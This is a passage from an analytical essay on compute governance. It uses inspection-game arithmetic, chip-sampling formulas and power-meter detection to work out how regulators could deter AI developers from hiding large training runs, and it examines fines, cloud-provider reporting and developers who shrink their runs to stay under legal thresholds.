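Zhang and colleagues would let firms lead in civilian areas such as shopping recommendations, where a mistake does little harm and regulators can't foresee what firms will build. The regulator would lead in military and safety-critical areas, and for any system above a capability threshold, which they don't define. A compute threshold such as the EU's could serve that purpose, since a developer that reaches it has to deal with the regulator before finishing the system.

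The running example is one instance of this framework, in which the rules are an inspection rate and a fine, the firm chooses whether to declare or hide, and J is 60 minus the expected penalty. Zhang and colleagues leave J and L as general functions, with no terms for inspection, detection or punishment, so their model can't produce a number for any of these. They announce a case study of self-driving cars but later defer it to future work. They also assume that the leader keeps its commitment, without asking why a regulator would do so.

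The option in which firms lead is hard to apply to hidden runs. A leader acts openly so that the follower can respond, and, as von Stengel remarks, a party with a duty to obey the law can't openly announce that it will break it. Firms can lead in choosing what to build, but when they are trying to hide runs, only the regulator can gain from announcing its plan.

### What false alarms cost

Inspectors sometimes accuse a developer that has done nothing wrong, perhaps because it has lost the records that would have cleared it. Let *e* be the chance that inspectors who check an honest developer will accuse it, and suppose the developer then pays the full penalty.

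An honest developer now expects to lose qeF, where *q* is the inspection rate and *F* the penalty. A developer who hides expects G − qdF, with gain *G* and detection probability *d*. Honesty is at least as good when −qeF ≥ G − qdF, which rearranges to

q(d − e)F ≥ G.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalise developers who comply. If the false-alarm rate *e* is 5 per cent, the required inspection rate is 60 / (0.75 × 300), or 26.7 per cent. This costs the regulator €0.08 million more per run, but each honest run now carries an expected loss of 0.267 × 0.05 × 300 = €4 million. Over 80 honest runs, the regulator makes about 21 inspections and wrongly fines about one developer €300 million.

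If the regulator always inspects at the lowest rate that deters, a larger penalty means fewer inspections, and an honest developer's expected loss stays at eG / (d − e), or 4. The regulator needs better evidence to reduce that loss. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter on the theory, notes that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest.

The regulator can choose how much evidence to require before accusing a developer. A lower standard catches more hidden runs but also leads to more accusations against innocent developers. Avenhaus models this choice for arms control, with an inspector who always verifies and announces in advance the false-alarm rate it will accept. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate at which the inspected state gains nothing by cheating, and the state then complies. If the inspector can't announce its strategy and can choose not to verify at all,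 full compliance isn't an equilibrium, because verifying a compliant state produces only false alarms.

A compute regulator can vary both the standard of evidence and the inspection rate. The table compares three invented standards. In each case, the penalty is 300 and the regulator inspects just often enough to deter a violation with a gain of 60.

| Standard of evidence | Detection *d* | False alarms *e* | Inspection rate | Inspection cost per run | Honest developer's expected loss |
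|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.60 | 0.01 | 33.9% | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| As above | 0.80 | 0.05 | 26.7% | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.20 | 26.7% | 1.33 | 16.00 |

The demanding standard is the best of the three, even though it misses two in five hidden runs. Making up for those misses with more frequent inspections costs the regulator an extra 0.36 per run, but the standard reduces honest developers' losses by about 3. The loose standard detects nearly all hidden runs, but it deters no better than the middle one and quadruples honest developers' losses.

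A proper appeal procedure helps even more. If a wrongly accused developer can clear its name and loses only €30 million in legal fees and delay, the required inspection rate falls back to 25.2 per cent and the expected loss drops from 4 to about 0.4. Avenhaus's arms-control models similarly assume that a false alarm harms the inspected state less than a proven violation does.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. With twelve monthly checks, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest developer would face at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) analyses an inspector who announces beforehand which observations will trigger an alarm at each stage. When the timing of an alarm doesn't affect anyone's payoff, only the overall chances of a false alarm and of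 a missed violation matter. The inspector then does best to collect observations and decide at the end, when it has the most information.

That is poor advice for a three-month training run if the danger begins when the model is finished. Avenhaus and Okada also study a version without a final stage, in which the inspector wants to detect violations early and the other side wants to delay detection. In this version, the inspector can judge a procedure by the average time before it raises a false alarm against an honest party and the average time before it correctly raises an alarm against a cheat. A compute regulator would want the first to be many years and the second to be a few weeks.

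### The range of workable fines

An honest developer who expects to lose too much from false alarms can leave. It may stop selling in the country or never enter the market, and states weighing a treaty have their own ways of staying out. Let *S* be what a developer gains by operating lawfully instead of leaving, after it has paid its compliance costs. The participation condition is

S − qeF ≥ 0, or qF ≤ S / e.

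The deterrence condition sets the lower limit, qF ≥ G / (d − e). Both conditions restrict the product of the inspection rate and the fine, so the regulator can lower one by raising the other. In the example, the product must be at least 60 / 0.75 = 80. If operating lawfully is worth 30, another invented figure, the product can be at most 30 / 0.05 = 600. A regulator that inspects 30 per cent of runs can set the fine anywhere from €267 million to €2 billion.

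The range narrows quickly as evidence gets worse. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the product must lie between 100 and 150, which at the same inspection rate means a fine between €333 million and €500 million. If operating lawfully were worth only 15, any fine large enough to deter cheating would also drive away the honest developer.

A workable fine exists only if

S ≥ eG / (d − e).

With the original figures, the right-hand side is 4, the same as the honest developer's expected loss from false alarms. The condition no longer includes the inspection rate or the fine, so the regulator can't adjust them to keep a developer in the market if it gains less than 4 from operating lawfully. The regulator has to improve detection, make fewer false accusations, lower the cost of complying or make participation more valuable, for example by giving compliant developers access to public contracts.

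These conditions assume that a developer treats a 1 per cent chance of losing €300 million the same as a certain loss of €3 million. A start-up that couldn't survive a single wrongful fine would leave well before the formula predicts. Very large fines are also less effective against such a firm, because it can't pay more than it has.

### The European cap

The fine required in the model may exceed the legal maximum. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, the class that includes large language models, at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion faces a fine of at most €300 million, the penalty in the running example.

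If the Commission inspected every run and always imposed the maximum fine, the expected penalty for hiding a run would be 0.8 × 300 = €240 million. Fines alone therefore could not deter a company that stood to gain more than this by hiding a run, whatever the inspection rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the limit falls to €225 million. €240 million is 2.4 per cent of turnover, or about nine days of revenue. A company might well expect to gain more than that from a hidden run that brought its next model to market a few weeks earlier.

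Capped fines deter fast-growing firms least, because the law counts turnover from the preceding financial year, while the gain from a hidden run comes later. A young laboratory with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so fines can deter it only from gains of up to €12 million. A training run near the frontier is worth much more than that to the firm.

Exclusion from the market could fill the gap. Suppose losing European customers for a year would cost the €10 billion developer €1 billion in profit. Adding the fine brings the total penalty to €1.3 billion, enough to deter gains of up to €1.04 billion if the regulator inspects every run. Inspecting 6 per cent of runs would be enough to deter a gain of €60 million.

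This calculation assumes that the authority would actually exclude the developer. Excluding a major developer also hurts the businesses and public bodies that use its models, and they would object loudly. If developers expect exclusion in only one of every five proven cases, the threat is worth €200 million, and together with the fine it can deter gains of up to €400 million. A statute that makes exclusion automatic would be more convincing, just as a fixed inspection rate is more convincing than a promise to inspect. New York's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement comes close to automatic exclusion.

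The EU's version is softer. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the sanction for ignoring the request, under Article 101, is again a fine with the same cap.

Excluding a developer from the European market has other weaknesses as a penalty. It doesn't threaten a developer that has few European customers or trains a model only for internal use. It also makes false alarms more serious, because an authority can refund a wrongful fine but can't give back customers who have moved to a competitor. Withholding computing power would affect developers that don't depend on the European market, if the authority could persuade chip suppliers and compute providers outside Europe to take part.

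### Learning from who enters

A regulator can also design a market so that non-compliant developers choose to stay out of it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study when this is possible. Their model concerns AI regulation in general and has no training runs or inspectors. A provider knows its own system, while the regulator sees only a limited sample of test results. The provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may charge for its service, depending on the system's test results.

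The regulator wants a menu of licences from which a non-compliant provider expects to earn no more than the fee, whichever licence it chooses, while a compliant provider expects to earn more than the fee from at least one. Only compliant providers then find entry worthwhile, so the regulator can infer compliance from the decision to enter.

Suppose the fee is 15 and the best possible licence pays 250 to a provider whose system passes a test and nothing to one whose system fails. A provider with a 5 per cent chance of passing expects 12.5, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. One with a 90 per cent chance expects 225 and enters. The fee divided by the maximum payment, here 6 per cent, works like the significance level in a statistical test whose starting assumption is that the provider doesn't comply. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof.

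Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect menu exists only if the distributions that the rule forbids form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. A system's distribution gives the probability of each possible test result. Convex means that any random mixture of two forbidden distributions is also forbidden, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

Convexity is required because expected earnings average out. If a licence would earn each of two failing systems at most 15 on average, a provider that switches between them at random also earns at most 15 on average. No licence can therefore enforce a rule that counts the mixture as compliant, because any licence that makes entry worthwhile for the mixture also makes it worthwhile for at least one of the failing systems.

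Ordinary checklists can violate this condition. Suppose a rule allows a model to give dangerous answers to at most 10 per cent of cybersecurity questions and 10 per cent of biology questions. One model fails with 16 per cent on cybersecurity and 2 per cent on biology, and another fails with the scores reversed. A provider that sends each question to one of them at random scores 9 per cent on both and passes without improving either model. If the regulator forbade every such mixture, it would also turn away an honest provider whose single model scores 9 per cent on both. A limit on an average, such as the mean rate of dangerous answers across all questions, avoids the problem.

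In a small simulation by Singh and colleagues, a strategic provider mixed three forbidden distributions equally. A regulator that compared the provider's results with each distribution separately granted a licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures did not. The team also tried the method on a standard set of bird photographs, in which most waterbirds appear against water. The payment for a model that often relied on the background to identify the bird couldn't cover the fee of 15. For a model trained to rely on it less, the payment reached the maximum of 250 as test results accumulated.

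A regulator can infer compliance from entry only if providers know how their own systems will perform and care only about expected profit. An overconfident developer with a failing system would still enter. The game-theoretic model also assumes that a provider that stays out has left the market, and it gives the regulator no way to check. A developer that declines a licence and trains in secret submits no test results, so the regulator would still need inspections to find it.

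## How likely is monitoring to reveal an undeclared run?

In the running example, an inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden run. A regulator could match that by checking about 80 randomly chosen chips, provided the run uses 2 per cent of the chips on the regulator's register and every check works. These conditions are hard to meet, because the regulator has to know where the chips are and each chip has to keep some trace of what it computed. No government has such a system yet. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European, American and British rules all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none includes an independent technical way to verify them.

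### Checking chips at random

Suppose a developer owns 1.5 million chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. The run's share of the chips, *f*, is 2 per cent. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 98 per cent chance of picking one that took no part. The chance of missing the run with every one of *s* picks is (1 − f)^s, so the chance of finding at least one chip that served the run is

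d = 1 − (1 − f)^s.

With 150 checks, the probability of detecting the run is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. The table compares this run with one that uses a tenth as many chips.

| Chips checked | Run uses 2% of chips | Run uses 0.2% of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 15% |
| 150 | 95% | 26% |
| 228 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,500 | nearly 100% | 95% |

As in an opinion poll, the total number hardly matters. If a hidden run uses 2 per cent of an owner's chips, checking 150 chips works about as well whether the owner has 15,000 or 15 million.

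A developer can hardly reduce the chance of detection by running more slowly on fewer chips. Suppose each chip keeps records for a month and the inspector checks 50 chips every month. A three-month run on 2 per cent of the chips faces 150 checks, and a six-month run on 1 per cent faces 300. The chance of detection is 95 per cent in both cases.

Checks can also fail. If a check on a chip that served the run finds the evidence with probability *v*, the formula becomes

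d = 1 − (1 − fv)^s.

When *v* is 50 per cent, 150 checks find the run only 78 per cent of the time, and the inspector needs about 300 to get back to 95 per cent. But extra checks help only if the failures are independent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a single fault has spoiled the records on every chip, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50 per cent.

More checks also bring more false alarms. Suppose each check on an innocent chip has a one in a thousand chance of producing a suspicious result. Over 150 checks, an honest developer has a 14 per cent chance of at least one such result. If the regulator requires two suspicious chips before making an accusation, the chance of a false accusation is 1 per cent. The chance of detecting an undeclared run, counting only chips that really served the run, falls from 95 to 80 per cent. With the €60 million gain and €300 million penalty from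 the running example, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises only from 24.6 to 25.2 per cent, while an honest developer's expected loss drops from about €10 million to €0.8 million.

### Shavit's monitoring design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed proposal for making chips keep evidence. The proposal combines changes to the chips, record-keeping by developers and control of the supply chain.

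Firmware, the software built into each chip, would pause the work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in memory. It would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of those weights, and store the hash where the chip's owner can't alter it. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector who finds a fingerprint would ask for the matching transcript, and the inspector and developer would test whether the training it describes produces those weights. Once verified, the transcript would show how much compute the run used. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that inspectors have a full list to sample from.

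The inspector also physically examines each sampled chip, checking its serial number, reading its log and looking for signs of tampering. Shavit wants physical checks because an owner with unlimited access to a chip may be able to defeat its electronic protections, but probably not without leaving marks. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

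Shavit's sampling formula extends the one above. Let *p* be the detection probability the inspector wants, *λ* the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, *T* the length of the run in days and *M* the length of one monitoring period. The number of chips to check in each period is at least

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f(1 − e^(−λM)))] × M / T.

The term 1 − e^(−λM) is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period, so it has the same role as *v*. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95 per cent. The factor M / T appears because a long run spans several rounds of checks.

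These are Shavit's figures for the yearly number of checks that would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Model | Checks if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | PaLM | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | projected | 771 | 77,200 |
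| 1.3 × 10^26 | projected | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | projected | too few chips for a one-year run | 58 |

The third run is just below the European threshold and the fourth is just above the American states' threshold. Enforcing the European threshold would take about 13 times as many checks as enforcing the American states' threshold, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips.

Shavit assumes that every chip works at its full speed of 10^15 operations a second. This assumption is deliberately cautious, since a developer with less efficient chips would need more of them and be easier to catch. The number of checks would fall from 6,020 to about 2,400 at the useful speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier for the run of 10^26 FLOP.

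For a worldwide regime, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as those in the table, and a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021 to verify the use of nuclear material. The estimate rises in proportion to the world's stock of computing power, so five times as many chips would require about 1,160 inspectors. Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow would limit the number of inspectors needed, but runs the size of today's largest would later go unchecked.

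The guarantee doesn't cover runs just above the threshold. A snapshot from the first 10^26 operations of a run doesn't show a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the threshold. The inspector can cover the smaller violations by setting the target at half the legal threshold, which requires about twice as many checks. Catching a run before it finishes also requires a lower target, with checks throughout the year. In the running example, finding a run averts harm of 100, but an inspector who arrives a month after the model is finished may avert much less.

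Much of the monitoring system doesn't exist yet. Ansari says Shavit's method of proving what a training run did still needs research. He also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Chips also do other heavy calculations, such as climate modelling, and some would have to be exempt until firmware can reliably distinguish these calculations from training.

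Random sampling can't make up for chips that are missing from the list. Let *r* be the chance that a hidden run takes place on monitored chips. The overall detection probability is then

d = r × [1 − (1 − fv)^s].

If *r* is 85 per cent and every check works, 150 checks find the run 81 per cent of the time. Doubling the checks raises this only to 85 per cent. Beyond that point, the regulator should spend its money on finding unknown chips instead of checking more known ones. Developers choose where to train, so *r* is probably lowest for the runs they most want to hide.

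### Letting a power meter choose the site

Electricity use is a cheaper signal and doesn't require new chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detection method on simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be running finished models for users. When the operator made no attempt to disguise training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It may perform worse in real data centres if they are less orderly than the simulated ones. Six months earlier, Ansari had pointed out that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection.

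Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when hidden runs are rare. If a regulator meters 500 data centres and two have hidden runs, it should expect about five false alarms and two correct ones. An alarm therefore justifies a visit, but is not enough on its own to justify punishment.

Used this way, the meter greatly reduces hiding in the inspection game. In the running example, an inspection is worthwhile when there is at least a 6.25 per cent chance that the developer is hiding a run. Without a meter or a commitment to inspect, the hiding rate settles at that level. The same payoffs can be applied to data centres whose operators deny training anything, with the regulator visiting only after an alarm. An alarm is 96 times as likely from a data centre with a hidden run as from an honest one, so a visit after an alarm is worthwhile once only 0.07 per cent of all these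 data centres are hiding a run. The hiding rate then settles at 0.07 per cent.

Hiding stays well below its original level even if the meter performs somewhat worse than in the simulations. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, the rate of hiding settles at 0.13 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it settles at 0.7 per cent, about a ninth of the original level. The calculation leaves out the cost of the meter, and the regulator still has to carry out a proper inspection after an alarm.

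### The compute provider as a third player

A developer that rents its chips must also hide an undeclared run from the compute provider or rely on the provider's silence. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Providers already have most of the information they need to do this. Billing and maintenance records show which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much data moved between them, which is often enough to estimate the type of work and the amount of computing.

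The provider could also lose money by reporting a customer. If a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days at a hypothetical price of €2 per chip-hour, the bill is €144 million. At a 30 per cent profit margin, a provider that expects to lose the contract by reporting the customer would give up about €43 million.

Suppose a provider is penalised for staying silent only if the regulator finds the run by itself. If the regulator inspects 25 per cent of runs and detects 80 per cent of the hidden ones it inspects, it finds 20 per cent of hidden runs. The fine for silence must then be at least 43 / 0.2, or about €216 million, for reporting to be the less expensive choice. If the regulator relies on providers' reports and halves its inspections, the necessary fine doubles to €432 million. Provider reports are therefore a poor replacement for inspections, because providers report partly because they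 fear being inspected.

Very large fines for silence also lead providers to report many innocent customers. If a provider would lose €1 million in goodwill by reporting an innocent customer but expects to lose €50 million by staying silent about a guilty one, it does best to report anyone with more than about a 2 per cent chance of guilt. Among customers near that cut-off, 49 in 50 reports would concern innocent customers, and the regulator would have to sort through them all.

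If reporting is voluntary, a provider that reports its customers may lose them to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to stay silent even if all would accept a common rule. Requiring every provider to report removes most of this disadvantage, at least within one country. The United States has no such requirement, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), which wrote in June that American cloud providers don't have to check who their customers are or tell the authorities what they learn.

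Congress has been debating a bill, RASA, that would extend export controls to remote use of chips. If it passed and the Commerce Department issued rules under it, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were allowed to use the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the opposing consideration that open access preserves American providers' market share and lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing. The bill concerns who may rent chips, so it wouldn't in itself require anyone to report a large training run by a permitted customer.

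Constitutional law may also limit what American providers can do on the government's behalf. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, considers challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which restricts searches. If a court struck down a reporting rule, providers would be back in the voluntary game.

### Runs split among several providers

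Splitting a run among providers resembles structuring, the banking term for breaking up a payment to avoid a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that detecting compute structuring is "probably both feasible and practical".

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. They also assume that the providers record how their chips are used, verify who their customers are, and share reports of large workloads with each other or with a central body. They count the method as a success if it delays a hidden model to three years or more, even if it can't prevent slow evasion entirely, because by then the frontier will have moved on and regulators will have had time to react.

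The reporting level needed to detect every large run depends on the number of providers and how well they verify customers' identities. Suppose each of *N* providers reports any customer whose total compute over 18 months exceeds *h*. A developer with one account at each provider can then use up to *N* × *h* without being reported. With ten providers and a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a reporting level of 10^25 ensures that any run above the threshold triggers at least one report. If the developer can pose as five different customers at each provider, the level has to fall to 2 × 10^24, and many more ordinary customers are reported. If providers combine their totals for each verified customer, they can set the reporting level at the legal threshold itself.

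Heim and colleagues add that even finding more than ten providers with enough capacity would be very difficult. They consider it relatively easy to detect a run spread over one provider's data centres, since that provider can see all of them. Detection across providers is harder because training details are commercially sensitive and competitors who exchange them may face antitrust problems. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers, so that a central body can add up the parts of a run without publishing who trained what.

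To detect a run split across providers, each provider has to recognise its own piece as training. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody was trying to mislead them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a study of measurements that reveal nothing about a customer's data, Tajdari (2026) warns that the defence against split runs fails if providers can't reliably recognise training on their own chips. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), recent advances could also let developers train at frontier scale on scattered hardware instead of in one large facility.

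The assumption about fewer than ten providers weakens if smaller collections of chips become useful for training. It also never covered developers that own their data centres, since there is no independent provider to ask. Seferis and Fist make a good case where chips are rented and governments cooperate, but their title is broader than that.

Alvin Moon, Padmaja Vedula, Jesse Geneson and Simon Bar-on developed one of the few game-theoretic models devoted to compute governance, which RAND published in June 2025 as *Strategies and detection gaps in a game-theoretic model of compute governance*. They warn that reporting requirements based only on FLOP may miss capable models. According to Ansari, they recommend combining compute-based detection with measures such as customer verification, because information about who a user is and what they intend doesn't depend on a compute threshold.

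Ansari also takes two technical signals from the RAND report. Training has a distinctive proportion of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It also uses a lot of power for a long time. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of only 150 kilowatts. A run on 30,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt would use 200 times as much, so power is a far better signal for the largest runs than for one like BLOOM's.

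The warning about FLOP matters here because a higher detection probability does not help when a capable model takes less compute than the threshold. Its developer has nothing to declare, and even a perfect inspection would find no violation. In the running example, raising *d* from 80 to 100 per cent reduces hiding but does not affect such a model. The regulator might at least learn from customer checks that a developer with a worrying purpose is renting a moderate number of chips.

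### Dividing inspections among sites

An inspectorate also has to decide which data centres to visit. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, study an inspector who divides fixed resources among several independent parties, with the IAEA as the main case. The inspector should spread the effort if each extra unit at a site is worth less than the one before, and concentrate it all on one site chosen at random if each extra unit is worth more.

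Each extra random check adds less to the chance of detection. If a hidden run uses 2 per cent of a site's chips, the first 75 checks there have a 78 per cent chance of finding it, and the next 75 add only 17 percentage points. Suppose a developer could hide the run at either of two such sites and the inspector can make 150 checks. If the inspector makes 75 at each site, the chance of finding the run is 78 per cent wherever it is. If the inspector instead picks one site at random and makes all 150 checks there, the chance is half of 95 per cent, or 48 per cent.

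Inspection has increasing returns when the first days at a site reveal little. Inspectors may have to learn how the site works and account for its equipment before they can notice anything odd. Suppose a developer hides a run at one of two sites, and an inspector has 100 days to divide between them. If the inspector spends *x* days at the site with the run, the chance of finding it is (x / 100)². Spending 50 days at each site gives a 25 per cent chance of finding the run. Spending all 100 days at one randomly chosen site gives a 50 per cent chance, provided that the developer doesn't learn the choice before deciding where to train.

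Most real inspections probably combine the two patterns, with a slow start followed by falling returns. In the next example, an inspectorate has 100 working days for ten data centres. Each visit takes 20 days of preparation, and each day after that allows five chip checks. A hidden run would again use 2 per cent of the chips at one site. The expected penalty is the overall chance of detection multiplied by the fine of €300 million.

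| Sites visited, chosen at random | Checks at each | Detection at a visited site | Overall chance of detection | Expected penalty (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | nearly 100% | 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 150 | 95% | 19% | 57 |
| 3 | about 67 | 74% | 22% | 67 |
| 4 | 25 | 40% | 16% | 48 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The inspectorate can deter a developer that gains 60 from hiding only by visiting three sites. The budget and the fine are the same in every row, so the difference comes from how the inspectorate divides its effort. Insisting on thorough visits, or on seeing as many sites as possible, would waste enough effort to lose deterrence.

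Avenhaus and Kilgour also ask for the smallest budget that deters every violation. With a gain of 60 and a penalty of 300, the chance of detection must be at least 20 per cent at every site, because a developer will choose the site where it is lowest. If preparation takes no time, 12 chip checks per site are enough, or 120 for all ten. A site where hiding would bring a gain of 120 needs a 40 per cent chance, which takes 26 checks. Larger sites also need more checks, because a run of a given size occupies a smaller share of their chips. An inspector who samples all the country's chips with equal probability makes this adjustment automatically.

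Sampling every site also helps detect a run spread across several of them. If the run in the two-site example used 1 per cent of the chips at each site instead of 2 per cent at one, 75 checks at each site would still find it 78 per cent of the time. This requires the inspector to have access to both sites and be able to recognise the evidence at each. In the international case, Shavit worries that a government might make several firms contribute chips to one secret run. An international inspector would then have to treat all owners' chips as a single pool, which takes many more checks and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

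Inspection schedules can cause disputes between states, because a government that is inspected more often than its neighbour will want to know why. In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) use game theory to provide a formal basis for dividing inspections, in keeping with the original nuclear non-proliferation treaty's emphasis on objectivity. For compute, an inspectorate could publish its estimates of each state's chip stock and of the gain from a hidden run, and use them to calculate the number of visits. States would find it easier to agree on the chip stock than on the gain.

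## Do compute thresholds lead developers to train smaller models?

In theory, compute thresholds lead developers to train smaller models, but only when they would otherwise have gone slightly over the threshold. Training a smaller model is a lawful way to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold, and the inspection game does not include this option. Nobody has documented an AI developer doing this. In the closest real case, the chip company Nvidia redesigned its products three times to fit under US export limits.

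### Stopping at the threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *a* be the size of the run a developer would choose if there were no rule, and let *T* be the threshold, both in units of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer cuts the run to *T*, it loses (a − T)²/2, so a small cut costs very little and a deep one costs a lot. If it goes over the threshold, it takes on duties that cost *K*. It therefore stops at the threshold when

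(a − T)²/2 < K, which means a < T + √(2K).

With T = 1 and K = 0.5, every developer with a preferred size between 1 and 2 stops at the threshold. A developer that prefers 1.5 loses only 0.125 by cutting its run, much less than the 0.5 it would lose by taking on the duties. One that prefers 3 would lose 2 by cutting its run, so it trains the full-sized model and accepts the duties. Runs therefore cluster at 10^25 FLOP, and none fall between 1 and 2 × 10^25. Economists call such a cluster "bunching" and look for it in tax records, where people may report incomes just below the point at which a higher tax begins.

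| Cost of duties *K* | Preferred sizes that stop at the threshold | Average cut, if preferred sizes are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 1 to 1.2 | 0.1 |

Cutting the cost of the duties reduces bunching, but the range of developers who avoid them shrinks only with the square root of that cost. A legislature therefore has to cut the cost to a quarter to halve the range. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce bunching in this example. With T = 2 and K = 0.5, the developers who stop short are those who wanted to use between 2 and 3 units of compute.

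Suppose instead that the duties are gradual, costing nothing at the threshold and 0.25 for each unit above it. A developer then cuts its run until cutting further would cost more than it saves. Developers that wanted between 1 and 1.25 stop at the threshold, and those that wanted more trim 0.25 from their runs. A developer that wanted 3 trains 2.75 and spends 0.44 on duties, close to the fixed 0.5. The gap above the threshold disappears, but even the largest runs shrink a little, which never happens under a fixed duty.

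Whether bunching is a failure depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to discourage large runs, some developers have complied without filing anything. But the rule works less well than it appears to if it is meant to let the regulator see who is training what, since with K = 0.5 the smallest run that anyone declares is twice the legal threshold.

The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. A provider above it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no such risk, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. If *r* is the chance that a model above the threshold escapes the duties and *s* is the chance that one below it gets them anyway, the range of bunching ends at T + √(2K(1 − r − s)). When *r* is 15 per cent and *s* is 36 per cent, only developers who wanted between 1 and 1.7 train smaller models to stay below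 the threshold. The power to designate narrows the range only if developers expect the Commission to use it.

### Shrink, hide or declare

A developer can also hide the run, so the inspection rate affects how many runs shrink. Suppose one unit of cost is €120 million. The duties then cost €60 million, the same as the gain from hiding in the running example. With that example's penalty and detection probability, the expected cost of hiding is €240 million times the inspection rate. The developer picks the cheapest of three options: performing the duties, shrinking the run or hiding it.

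| Inspection rate | Expected penalty (€ million) | Developers who shrink | Developers who hide | Developers who declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.6 | 1 to 1.4 | above 1.4 | none |
| 16% | 38.4 | 1 to 1.8 | above 1.8 | none |
| 26% | 62.4 | 1 to 2 | none | above 2 |
| 50% | 120 | 1 to 2 | none | above 2 |

Stricter inspection leads more developers to shrink their runs, until hiding a run is no longer worthwhile. After that, only less burdensome duties or a different threshold would change how many do so. The developers with the largest runs switch from hiding them to declaring them, which is probably what the regulator wants. The example assumes that the penalty and the chance of detection are the same for every hidden run. Large runs are easier to detect, so in practice the developers with the largest runs would stop hiding them sooner.

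### A threshold on openness

Few published models let a developer choose its position relative to a legal threshold. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does, but its threshold measures openness instead of compute. The threshold reflects rules such as the EU AI Act, which exempts some open-source AI models from documentation duties.

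The model has two firms. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose model with performance α₀, and a "specialist" can adapt it to a particular use. Openness, written ω, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every component is public and free of restrictions. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The regulator announces an openness threshold θ and a penalty *p* for releasing a model below it.
2. The two firms bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue.
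3. The generalist chooses ω, or decides not to release the model.
4. The specialist raises the model's performance from α₀ to α₁.

Revenue equals the final performance α₁. The generalist also earns a reputational reward ε for openness, and *c* is the cost of running the model. Their payoffs are

generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω < θ;

specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

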